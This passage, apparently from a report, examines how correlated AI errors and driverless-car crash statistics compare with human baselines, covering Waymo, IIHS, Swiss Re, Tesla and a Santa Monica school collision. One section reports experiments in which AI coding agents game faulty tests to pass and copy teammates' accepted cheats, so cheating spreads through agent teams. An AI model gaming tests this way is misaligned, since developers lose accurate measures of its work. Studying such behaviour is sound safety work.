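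The same expression shows the limits of Schneier and Sanders's suggestion to ask a model the same question repeatedly in slightly different ways and combine the answers. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of agents running on the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, so ten agents were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. A prediction market of ten agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent at 70.2%. The study used open models such as Llama and Mistral, and rewording the questions might have reduced the correlation somewhat.

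### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in that a backlog built up. Some cars stood at junctions while they waited for a reply.

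Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and some had ordinary causes such as traffic jams. Requests rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service about an hour later.

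The city's account focuses on the emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stationary Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars at least 63 times. The cars also got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

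Injury rates per mile capture almost none of this. A stationary car adds no miles, and it adds no crash unless somebody hits it. Crash statistics also leave out harm to a patient waiting for a delayed ambulance. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation which found that Waymo's cars may reduce many of the risks of human driving while creating new ones, such as disrupting emergency services.

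Each car was arguably doing what its designers intended. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment. Asking for help is cautious for one car, but it creates a shared weakness when hundreds of cars depend on the same team.

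Human drivers also blocked junctions that evening, and Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the power cut. SFMTA accepts that it cannot cleanly separate the two effects using its records. But the human drivers didn't all depend on one help desk. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze in an earthquake, flood or fire. SFMTA wants emergency-planning requirements to increase with fleet size. A limit on injuries per mile would not achieve this, because a company could double its fleet, and with it the number of cars that might stop at once, without changing its injury rate.

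### Whether two systems fail on the same cases

When a person and an AI check each other's work, they miss the errors they both make. If each is right 80% of the time, they may make the same mistakes or completely different ones. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) measures this overlap with error consistency, which compares how often two decision-makers agree with how often they would agree by chance.

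Suppose a radiologist and an AI each misread 20 out of the same 100 scans. They agree on a scan, in this sense, if both are right or both are wrong. If their errors were unrelated, the expected agreement would be:

c_exp = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Error consistency is a statistic called Cohen's kappa (κ). It divides the agreement beyond chance by the largest amount possible:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

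Here c_obs is the agreement actually observed. If both misread the same 14 scans, each also misreads 6 that the other gets right, so they agree on 88 of the 100. Then κ = (0.88 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.63. Other amounts of overlap give these results:

| Scans that both misread | Scans on which they agree | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 1 |
| 14 | 88 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 68 | 0 |
| 0 | 60 | −0.25 |

All four rows have the same error rates. In the top row, a second reader catches no errors, while in the bottom row, at least one of the two readers is right about every scan.

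Geirhos and colleagues compared people with image-recognition networks on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The average κ was 0.33 between two people and 0.07 between people and a standard network, while two networks with quite different designs scored 0.71. If both members of each pair got 20 of 100 pictures wrong, those values would mean about 9, 5 and 15 shared errors, respectively. People and networks therefore made largely different mistakes, while the two networks made much the same ones.

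These were image networks from 2020 or earlier, and the gap between people and networks was narrower for some other kinds of picture, such as silhouettes. The measure is also crude, because it records whether the person and the network were both wrong but ignores what they answered. A radiologist who mistakes a tumour for a cyst would count as agreeing with an AI that mistakes it for a fracture. *Mistakes as Epistemic Signatures* warns that such coarse statistics can hide differences that would help people reduce the errors.

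### Shared errors across language models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did highly accurate models from different companies. A hospital that buys two models from different vendors therefore gets less protection against shared errors than it might expect.

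These percentages leave out how often two models are wrong at the same time. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by taking all the pairs of answers in which at least one model is wrong and calculating the share in which both give the same wrong answer.

More recent studies also find that models' errors overlap a great deal. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three older models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had an average correlation of 0.77. The study gives a typical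 range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but the comparison is rough because the human figures come from earlier research and surprising events push all forecasters' errors in the same direction.

Models might also appear to share errors because the answer key is wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a test of rough numerical estimates. Two models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures that give less weight to extreme questions. About 5.5% of the key's answers looked doubtful, and removing them made little difference. When one model answered a question repeatedly, the random part of its error varied independently between answers. Averaging many answers removes that part but leaves the error they share.

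Shared errors make it riskier to have one model check another. When Kim and colleagues used models to mark other models' answers, the markers gave credit for wrong answers they would have given themselves. They therefore overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially ones from the same company. If the hospital had a second model check the note-taker's work, that model would probably find too few errors, leading the hospital to conclude that the notes were safer than they are.

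Shared errors can also fall repeatedly on the same person. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for a job. If 20 employers chose at random, an applicant's chance of getting no interview would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Some of them may have been poor candidates whom careful human recruiters would also have turned down. But when the models misjudge an applicant in the same way, applying to more employers does not help that person much.

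### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents that work in teams can also influence each other, so it is even less safe to assume that their failures are independent. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to see whether they would copy a teammate's cheating. One way to cheat was to write code that recognised a faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' earlier programs and whether the system had accepted them. When the record included an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left it in the record, 34% of the agents that came next still cheated.

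Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheating agent in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, the share that cheated on the first problem reached only 12%.

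The variance formula assumes that the failure rate p stays the same while r changes. In Vaid's teams, one accepted cheat raised p from a few per cent to over 90%. A developer who tested the agents one at a time would have measured a failure rate of 7% and had no reason to expect this increase.

Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Every task was a programming problem that no agent could solve honestly, which is unusual in ordinary work. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem in the large networks, and Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any test. The results show that cheating can spread quickly in some teams, but they don't establish a general rate, so a company that deploys a team of agents would have to test that team.

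### When unfamiliar errors are an advantage

Strange errors are a problem if people have to catch them unaided, but an AI whose errors are unlike people's can be very useful as a checker. Suppose a clinician misses 10% of the errors in a set of notes and an AI misses 30%. If their misses are unrelated, only 3% of the errors get past both. If a more accurate AI missed everything the clinician missed, 10% would still get past both.

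*To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published papers on AI. Human researchers confirmed that 263 of them were real, over four per paper. The checker also raised about one false alarm per paper, and it found only 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had planted. It was still valuable because it caught mistakes that the papers' authors, and presumably most of the reviewers, had missed.

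Even language models differ enough that several together can find more mistakes than one. In Litvak's study, the best AI system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, while all the systems together caught 93. Pooling worked there because only one system had to catch an error, whereas the majority vote on Colombian law needed most of the models to be right. However, Litvak did not count the false alarms, which someone has to sort through.

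A fair comparison also has to account for correlation between human errors. Doctors learn from the same textbooks and follow the same fashions. For decades in the twentieth century, many doctors and childcare books advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, which increased the risk of cot death. The programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment worked separately and still produced programs that failed on the same inputs. If human forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.2, ten of them are worth about 3.6 independent forecasters. Ten AI models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.3 independent models. The human group is still more diverse, but by much less than if people's errors were unrelated.

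A shared flaw can be easier to notice and repair than thousands of separate ones. San Francisco's officials knew about the stationary Waymos within hours, and the company then updated its whole fleet faster than any city could retrain all its human drivers. Waymo can now mark an area as having a power cut, and Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes a Waymo director as saying that cars at dark traffic lights there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

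Central control also allows a company to take every car off the road before failures occur. Waymo suspended its Bay Area service during a storm in November 2026 (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026). But a repair usually comes after the first failure and may not prevent the next. In July 2026, Waymo cars stuck in holiday traffic ran out of battery and blocked roads for hours (Trock, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, 2026). Any mistake in an update also reaches the whole fleet.

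## Driving crash rates compared with human drivers

Driving offers better data for a human baseline than most other work AI does. Police record crashes, governments estimate miles driven, and insurers track claims. Waymo publishes comparisons of its driverless taxis' crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance.

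Comparing crash rates requires several choices. Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers under every reasonable set of choices, but the size of the gap varies a good deal. A careless analyst could even conclude that the cars crash more often than people do.

### From crash reports to a percentage

To compare crash rates, an analyst first needs an outcome that is recorded in roughly the same way for driverless cars and human drivers. Until June 2025, American regulators required companies to report any physical contact involving a driverless car, however slight. Human drivers generally have to report a crash to the police only if it causes injury or damage above a threshold, often $1,000, and many don't report even those crashes.

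Waymo therefore leaves minor bumps out of its main comparison. It counts crashes that injured somebody, crashes that set off an airbag, and crashes that seriously injured or killed somebody. A crash counts no matter who caused it or who was hurt, so an injured pedestrian matters as much as an injured passenger. The crash counts in this table follow from the rates and percentages that Waymo publishes:

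| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected of human drivers | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Human crash rates have to count vehicles in crashes, because that is what Waymo counts for its own fleet. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then collide. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that drives 100 miles and then collides with someone else's car has done as well as they did, but it would look twice as bad against a benchmark of one crash per 200 miles.

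American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Counting crashes instead of vehicles would therefore lower the human crash rate by 44%. If the same ratio holds for injury crashes in Waymo's cities, the human benchmark would drop from 3.77 to about 2.1, and Waymo's 82% reduction would shrink to 68%.

The next step is to divide by miles driven on similar roads. Waymo leaves freeways out of the comparison and counts only passenger vehicles on the human side. It also builds a separate benchmark for each city, because injury rates differ widely between them:

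| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

An analyst who used the Los Angeles benchmark for San Francisco would put Waymo's reduction there at 73% instead of 90%. For a less safe system, the same mistake could reverse the conclusion. A driverless car with 3 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco would have 55% fewer than human drivers there, but 20% more than human drivers in Los Angeles.

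San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers, so the overall 82% figure depends heavily on that city's benchmark. Within each city, Waymo weights the benchmark toward the districts where its cars drive most, because dense districts usually have more crashes per mile. It can't adjust for the time of day, because nobody publishes hourly mileage figures for each district.

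Waymo also adjusts for human crashes that never reach police files. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the recorded human rate by 0.68, the share that is reported. It doesn't adjust its own figures, because it has to report its crashes and its cars' sensors detect them. Without the correction, the human benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%.

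The 32% is a national estimate, and the true share may differ between cities. But Waymo doesn't correct the human figures for airbag crashes, and the reduction in those crashes is also 82%, so the correction can't be the main reason that Waymo's cars look safer. Leaving out the correction and also confusing crashes with crashed vehicles would give a benchmark of about 1.4, and Waymo would still have 53% fewer injury crashes.

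The comparison needs a confidence interval. If crashes are independent, a count of N has a plausible range of roughly N ± 2√N. For Waymo's 183 injury crashes, that is about 156 to 210, or 79% to 85% fewer than the human benchmark. The benchmark itself adds little uncertainty because it covers billions of miles. For the three most serious crashes, the range is proportionally much wider, about 0.6 to 8.8, but the reduction is still at least 85%.

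These intervals account only for chance, so a narrow interval does not guarantee that the benchmark is right. For example, leaving out the correction for unreported crashes changes the injury result by eight percentage points, more than the full width of its interval.

### The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study

Waymo's own staff developed most of these methods, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American motor insurers, published one in July 2026, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). It accounts for unreported crashes by removing driverless crashes that an ordinary person would not have reported, rather than adjusting the human figures.

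They started with the reports that Waymo and other companies had filed with NHTSA, and narrowed them down as follows:

| Step | Number left |
|---|---|
| Reports for July 2021 to December 2024 | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, after removing duplicates | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation engaged | 736 |
| Crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported | 159 |
| Those involving Waymo cars | 89 |
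| Those involving Waymo cars with no human driver | 64 |

The three researchers read the company's description of each crash and judged whether a person would have reported it. They tried to imagine the car without its expensive sensors or the company's name on its side. If somebody complained of pain but left the scene, they generally assumed that nobody would have reported the crash. At least two of the three had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases.

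This test is subjective, but the researchers found some support for their judgements. The companies reported police involvement in 68% of the crashes that the researchers considered reportable, 42% of the borderline ones and 16% of the rest.

Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in this period, and the 64 crashes amount to 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Only 25 of the 64 were clear cases, and the other 39 were borderline. Changing the definition of a crash has a dramatic effect:

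| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% fewer |
| Clearly or possibly reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% fewer |
| All crashes, however minor | 372 | 7.45 | 83% more |

The last row compares every crash that Waymo reported, however minor, with only those human crashes that were reported to the police. Critics who quote the total number of driverless crashes without sorting them make the same mistake.

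The results also varied by city:

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin figure comes from two crashes in about half a million miles, so it is almost no evidence of how safe the cars were there. The overall human rate weights each city by how much humans drive there, although Waymo drove most of its miles in Phoenix and San Francisco. Reweighting the human rates to match Waymo's mileage changes the overall reduction from 68% to 67%.

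### Why the San Francisco figures differ

Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco was 35% lower than that of human drivers, while Waymo reports a 90% reduction. Most of the gap arises because the 35% figure covers crashes of every severity, while Waymo's figure covers only injury crashes. For injury crashes alone, Teoh and colleagues found a rate of 0.31 per million miles for Waymo and 1.27 for human drivers, a reduction of 76%.

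The baselines also cover different places. Waymo drove mainly in San Francisco during the study, but the human figures covered the whole urban area, including Oakland. Human drivers there had 1.27 recorded injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in the parts of San Francisco it serves is 6.71, or about 4.6 before the correction for unreported crashes. The two comparisons also cover different years.

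Waymo's benchmark is the better match for the traffic its taxis join, since a taxi in central San Francisco doesn't replace a trip through an Oakland suburb. But the benchmark is more than three times the recorded regional rate, so it depends heavily on Waymo's adjustment for location. A stricter test compares Waymo's own rate of 0.67, which includes minor injuries that a person might never report, with the recorded regional rate of 1.27. Waymo's cars would still have 47% fewer injury crashes.

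The 35% may also be too low, because police in the San Francisco area seem to record fewer minor crashes, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. Injury crashes make up 53% of the human total there, compared with 29% in Phoenix. Part of this difference probably comes from the damage threshold for reporting a crash, which was $1,000 in California and $300 in Arizona.

### Insurance claims as another measure

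With insurance claims, researchers don't have to guess what a person would have told the police. Swiss Re, a large reinsurer, and Waymo compared claims made by other people against Waymo with those made against human drivers. Their first study covered 3.8 million driverless miles. According to Waymo, property damage claims were 76% less frequent than for human drivers, and there were no bodily injury claims.

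A second study, *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest-generation human-driven vehicles?* (2024), covered about 25 million miles and added a stricter baseline. Waymo's cars are fairly new, and new cars have safety features that older ones lack, such as automatic emergency braking. Swiss Re therefore also compared Waymo with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021:

| Baseline | Property damage claims | Bodily injury claims |
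|---|---|---|
| All human-driven cars | 88% fewer | 92% fewer |
| Cars from 2018 to 2021 | 86% fewer | 90% fewer |

These figures imply that the newer cars had roughly a fifth fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general, which explains very little of Waymo's result.

Insurance claims data also has weaknesses. People may be quicker to claim against a rich technology company than against a neighbour, or the company may settle some complaints before they become claims. Waymo also took part in the research. These problems differ from those in police data, so it is encouraging that the results from both sources point in the same direction.

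### How strong the evidence on injuries is

The methods give the most similar results for injuries. Waymo raised the human crash rate to allow for unreported crashes and found an 82% reduction. Teoh and colleagues instead lowered the driverless rate and found an 81% reduction, based on 14 Waymo injury crashes. The severity of seven other Waymo crashes was unknown, but if all seven had caused injuries, the reduction would still have been about 72%.

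A regulator could reasonably conclude that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than average drivers on the same streets. Under a stricter rule, the result could depend on whether the benchmark is corrected. Waymo's injury rate is 18% of its corrected benchmark, which would pass with the French k of 0.2, and 26% of the uncorrected one, which would fail.

The average human driver is a fairly undemanding standard because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo says it can't calculate a local crash rate for sober drivers, since nobody knows how many miles people drive drunk. It compares its cars with a model of an attentive driver, but only in particular traffic conflicts. If leaving out impaired and reckless drivers halved the human injury rate (an invented figure), Waymo's rate would be 64% lower than that of the remaining drivers.

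Driverless taxis often travel empty, and an empty car has no occupants to injure. In 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, the Waymo was empty. This helps explain Waymo's low injury rate, but probably not most of it. Waymo points out that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes.

Empty trips could also increase traffic. At Waymo's current crash rate, though, injury crashes would increase only if its cars drove more than five miles for every mile of human driving they replaced.

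Waymo's cars also have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. They had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with 404 expected of human drivers, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, but only a sixth of those expected of human drivers.

In the IIHS data on two-vehicle crashes, other drivers rear-ended a Waymo 13 times, and a Waymo rear-ended another vehicle twice. A Waymo can obey every rule and still be hit from behind, but the Waymos may also have braked in ways that surprised other drivers. Crash counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

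These figures cover only Waymo. Teoh and colleagues also counted 41 driverless crashes involving Cruise, a rival that stopped running driverless cars in October 2023, but couldn't calculate a crash rate because Cruise had not published the necessary mileage. A company that publishes its mileage may well be safer than one that doesn't. Waymo's record also combines many versions of its software, but mostly reflects recent ones, since about 80% of its miles date from 2025 and 2026.

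### Tesla's comparison and its critics

Tesla publishes crash figures for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. The figures therefore reflect the driver and the software together, and don't show how safe the software would be by itself.

In 2026, Electrek, a news site about electric cars, reported Tesla's figure of one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD. By November, according to Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. The advantage is much smaller against some of Tesla's other baselines, which Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) lists:

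| Baseline | Miles per major collision | FSD's advantage at 5.3 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| All American drivers | 660,000 | 8.0 times |
| Teslas driven manually, without active safety features | 855,000 | 6.2 times |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million | 2.4 times |

Active safety features include automatic emergency braking. The last row is the relevant comparison for someone who already owns a recent Tesla and is deciding whether to switch on FSD. *New Tesla FSD safety data* (Koopman, 2025) made this point about Tesla's figures at the time, in which FSD's advantage shrank from almost six times to 1.8 times. The average American car is more than 12 years old, so almost any new car would do well against it.

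Tesla also defines crashes differently for its own cars and for the national average, which biases the comparison. For its own cars, it mostly counts a major collision when an airbag or similar device deploys. For the national average, it uses a federal estimate of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. Cars often need towing when no airbag has deployed, so the national average includes crashes that Tesla would not count for its own cars.

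Waymo's data shows that human drivers in the cities where it operates have 1.06 crashes per million miles in which an airbag goes off in their own vehicle. Tesla's national average for human drivers works out at 1.5 major collisions per million miles, even though it includes motorway driving, which is usually safer. The two sources cover different roads, so they don't allow an exact correction, but Tesla's human baseline looks too high.

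Road type matters because FSD may do more of its driving on easy roads than human drivers do. Motorhead reports that 42% of FSD miles were off the highway in Tesla's October 2026 report, up from 36% a year earlier. In late 2025, Tesla estimated that American drivers had a major collision every 1.5 million miles on highways and every 505,000 miles elsewhere. If those drivers also did 42% of their miles off the highway, they would have one about every 820,000 miles. Using that baseline reduces FSD's advantage from 8.0 times to about 6.5.

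But federal data has no matching split between highways and other roads, so for this adjustment Tesla applies the pattern from its own manually driven cars to the whole country. Koopman adds that Tesla doesn't clearly explain what it classes as a highway. Fast rural roads can have several times the death rate of interstates, so putting them in the same category could make the comparison badly misleading.

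Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active within five seconds of the impact, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over in a dangerous situation and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla counts it as a manual-driving crash. This makes FSD look safer and can also make manual driving look worse.

Tesla argues that its best evidence is the comparison within its own fleet, because the same sensors record both FSD and manual driving. This solves the problem of different crash definitions, but drivers still choose when to use FSD. They may switch it off in heavy rain or at a confusing junction, leaving the riskier miles to manual driving. The 2.4-fold advantage is therefore weak evidence that FSD prevents crashes. Tesla could provide better evidence by comparing FSD and manual driving on the same roads in the same conditions, or by randomly choosing the days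 on which volunteers may use FSD.

Tesla also runs some robotaxis without a supervisor inside. Motorhead counts 24 crashes involving them in nearly 2 million miles up to September 2026. That is about 12 per million miles, or three times the human rate in the IIHS study, but this comparison repeats the mistake of setting all of a company's reports against only the human crashes known to the police. Fewer of the Tesla crashes are likely to be trivial, because companies have not had to report the slightest contacts since June 2025. Someone would still have to sort them, as Teoh and colleagues did for Waymo, before comparing them with human crashes.

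### How far the evidence can show fewer deaths

Deaths are so rare per mile that even Waymo's record is barely long enough to judge its death rate. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to compare their death rate with that of American drivers, which was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. Showing that its rate was 20% lower would take about 11 billion miles, roughly 40 times what Waymo has driven so far.

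A larger improvement takes fewer miles to detect. A fleet whose true fatal crash rate was 80% lower than that of human drivers could probably show that it was safer after driving the distance over which human drivers would have about six fatal crashes. Human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have had about six in Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

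Waymo does not publish a separate figure for fatal crashes. They are included in its three crashes with serious injury or death, so there can have been at most three, apart from any for which it has not obtained a police report. If human drivers would have had six on average, luck alone could give them these low totals:

| Fatal crashes | Chance of so few with average human drivers |
|---|---|
| 1 or fewer | 2% |
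| 2 or fewer | 6% |
| 3 or fewer | 15% |

Researchers usually want this chance to be below 5%. Only one fatal crash would therefore be fairly good evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in fatal crashes less often than human drivers, but two or three would not be enough.

Even this calculation may favour Waymo, because the human rate covers whole urban areas. About a fifth of the human crashes in the IIHS study, but none of Waymo's, happened on roads with speed limits above 45 mph, and crashes at high speed are more likely to be fatal. If the human rate on Waymo's streets were half the rate for whole urban areas, human drivers would average about three fatal crashes over the same distance, and would have one or none about 20% of the time by chance. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistical test of deaths.

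The large reduction in serious injuries is still a reason to expect fewer deaths, since most things that prevent severe crashes should prevent fatal ones too. Waymo has reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver.

Those simulations can't include fatal crashes that only a driverless car would cause. In 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which hit the pedestrian and then dragged them along the road. A set of crashes that human drivers caused probably wouldn't include a failure like that.

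## Judging a single crash against a careful driver

To judge whether a driverless car handled a particular crash well, people usually ask what a good driver would have done in the same situation. Fleet averages are little help with this. After one of its cars hit a child near a school in January 2026, Waymo responded with a computer model of an attentive human driver. Critics replied that a careful driver does more than pay attention, and might not have hit her at all.

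### The Santa Monica collision

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but doesn't regulate vehicles. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), draws on video from the car and a school surveillance camera.

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January, an empty Waymo that had just dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, turned into 24th Street. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane for a stop sign. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, on the side away from the Waymo, and crossed quickly between that vehicle and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

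The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a zone with a 15 mph limit had ended only about 40 feet earlier. A car doing 17 mph covers 40 feet in about 1.6 seconds. The NTSB's account doesn't give the Waymo's speed inside the slower zone.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the federal regulator's own inquiry, adds that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby.

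Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* reports that the company's car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so an impact at 14 mph has over five times the energy of one at 6 mph (14²/6² ≈ 5.4). Waymo's car lost at least 88% of its energy before the impact, while the modelled human's car would have lost about 32%. But if both had braked equally hard, at a rate typical of an emergency stop on a dry road, the human would have started braking only about 0.3 seconds later.

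### Waymo's model of an attentive driver

Waymo calls its reference driver NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". A conflict is a situation that will end in a collision unless somebody reacts. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* describes the NIEON driver as neither sleepy nor intoxicated, and as watching the road ahead for the whole conflict. Waymo acknowledges that no real person drives like this all the time.

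To use the model, researchers recreate a conflict in a simulator and put the NIEON driver in place of the person or software that had to respond. They estimate when an attentive person would react, then apply a second model of how that person would brake or swerve. The simulation shows whether the vehicles still collide and, if so, at what speed.

Reaction time is the hardest input to set because danger on a real road can develop gradually, with no clear signal from which to start timing. An older method gave drivers fixed reaction times, from about 0.7 seconds for an expected event to 1.5 seconds for a surprise, based on laboratory experiments that timed responses to a clear signal such as a buzzer.

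Waymo's researchers measure reaction time from the moment something first violates the driver's expectations. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes their approach, in which surprising evidence then builds up until the driver responds. Drivers react quickly when the car in front brakes hard, because the evidence arrives all at once, but take longer when another car drifts slowly out of its lane, because the evidence builds up gradually. Waymo argues that assuming a fixed reaction time makes people seem too slow in sudden emergencies and too quick in gradual ones.

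Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, compared Waymo's software with the NIEON driver. They returned to the fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, that Waymo had already reconstructed, and simulated 16 conflicts in which another road user had started the trouble:

| | Waymo's software | NIEON driver |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided, out of 16 | 12 | 10 |
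| Reduction in the risk of serious injury | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two collisions out of 16 is small, but the software also left a lower risk of serious injury than the NIEON driver in every conflict. The conflicts were simulated, and Waymo built both the software and the reference driver. The results match those in *Benchmarking AV Safety*, so they may describe an older version of the software.

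### Whether a careful driver would already have slowed down

Scanlon and colleagues distinguish between avoiding a conflict and responding well once it has begun, and their study covers only the response. The NIEON driver takes over after the conflict has begun, at the car's existing speed. Waymo's figure of 14 mph for Santa Monica therefore seems to be for an attentive person who was also approaching at 17 mph. It doesn't show whether a careful person would have approached at 17 mph.

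The comparison with NIEON can also hide some of the software's strengths, because it leaves out collisions that the software prevented without any emergency manoeuvre. In Waymo's earlier simulations of the Chandler crashes, its software prevented more than half of the avoidable collisions this way, for example by slowing early to let the vehicle in front turn.

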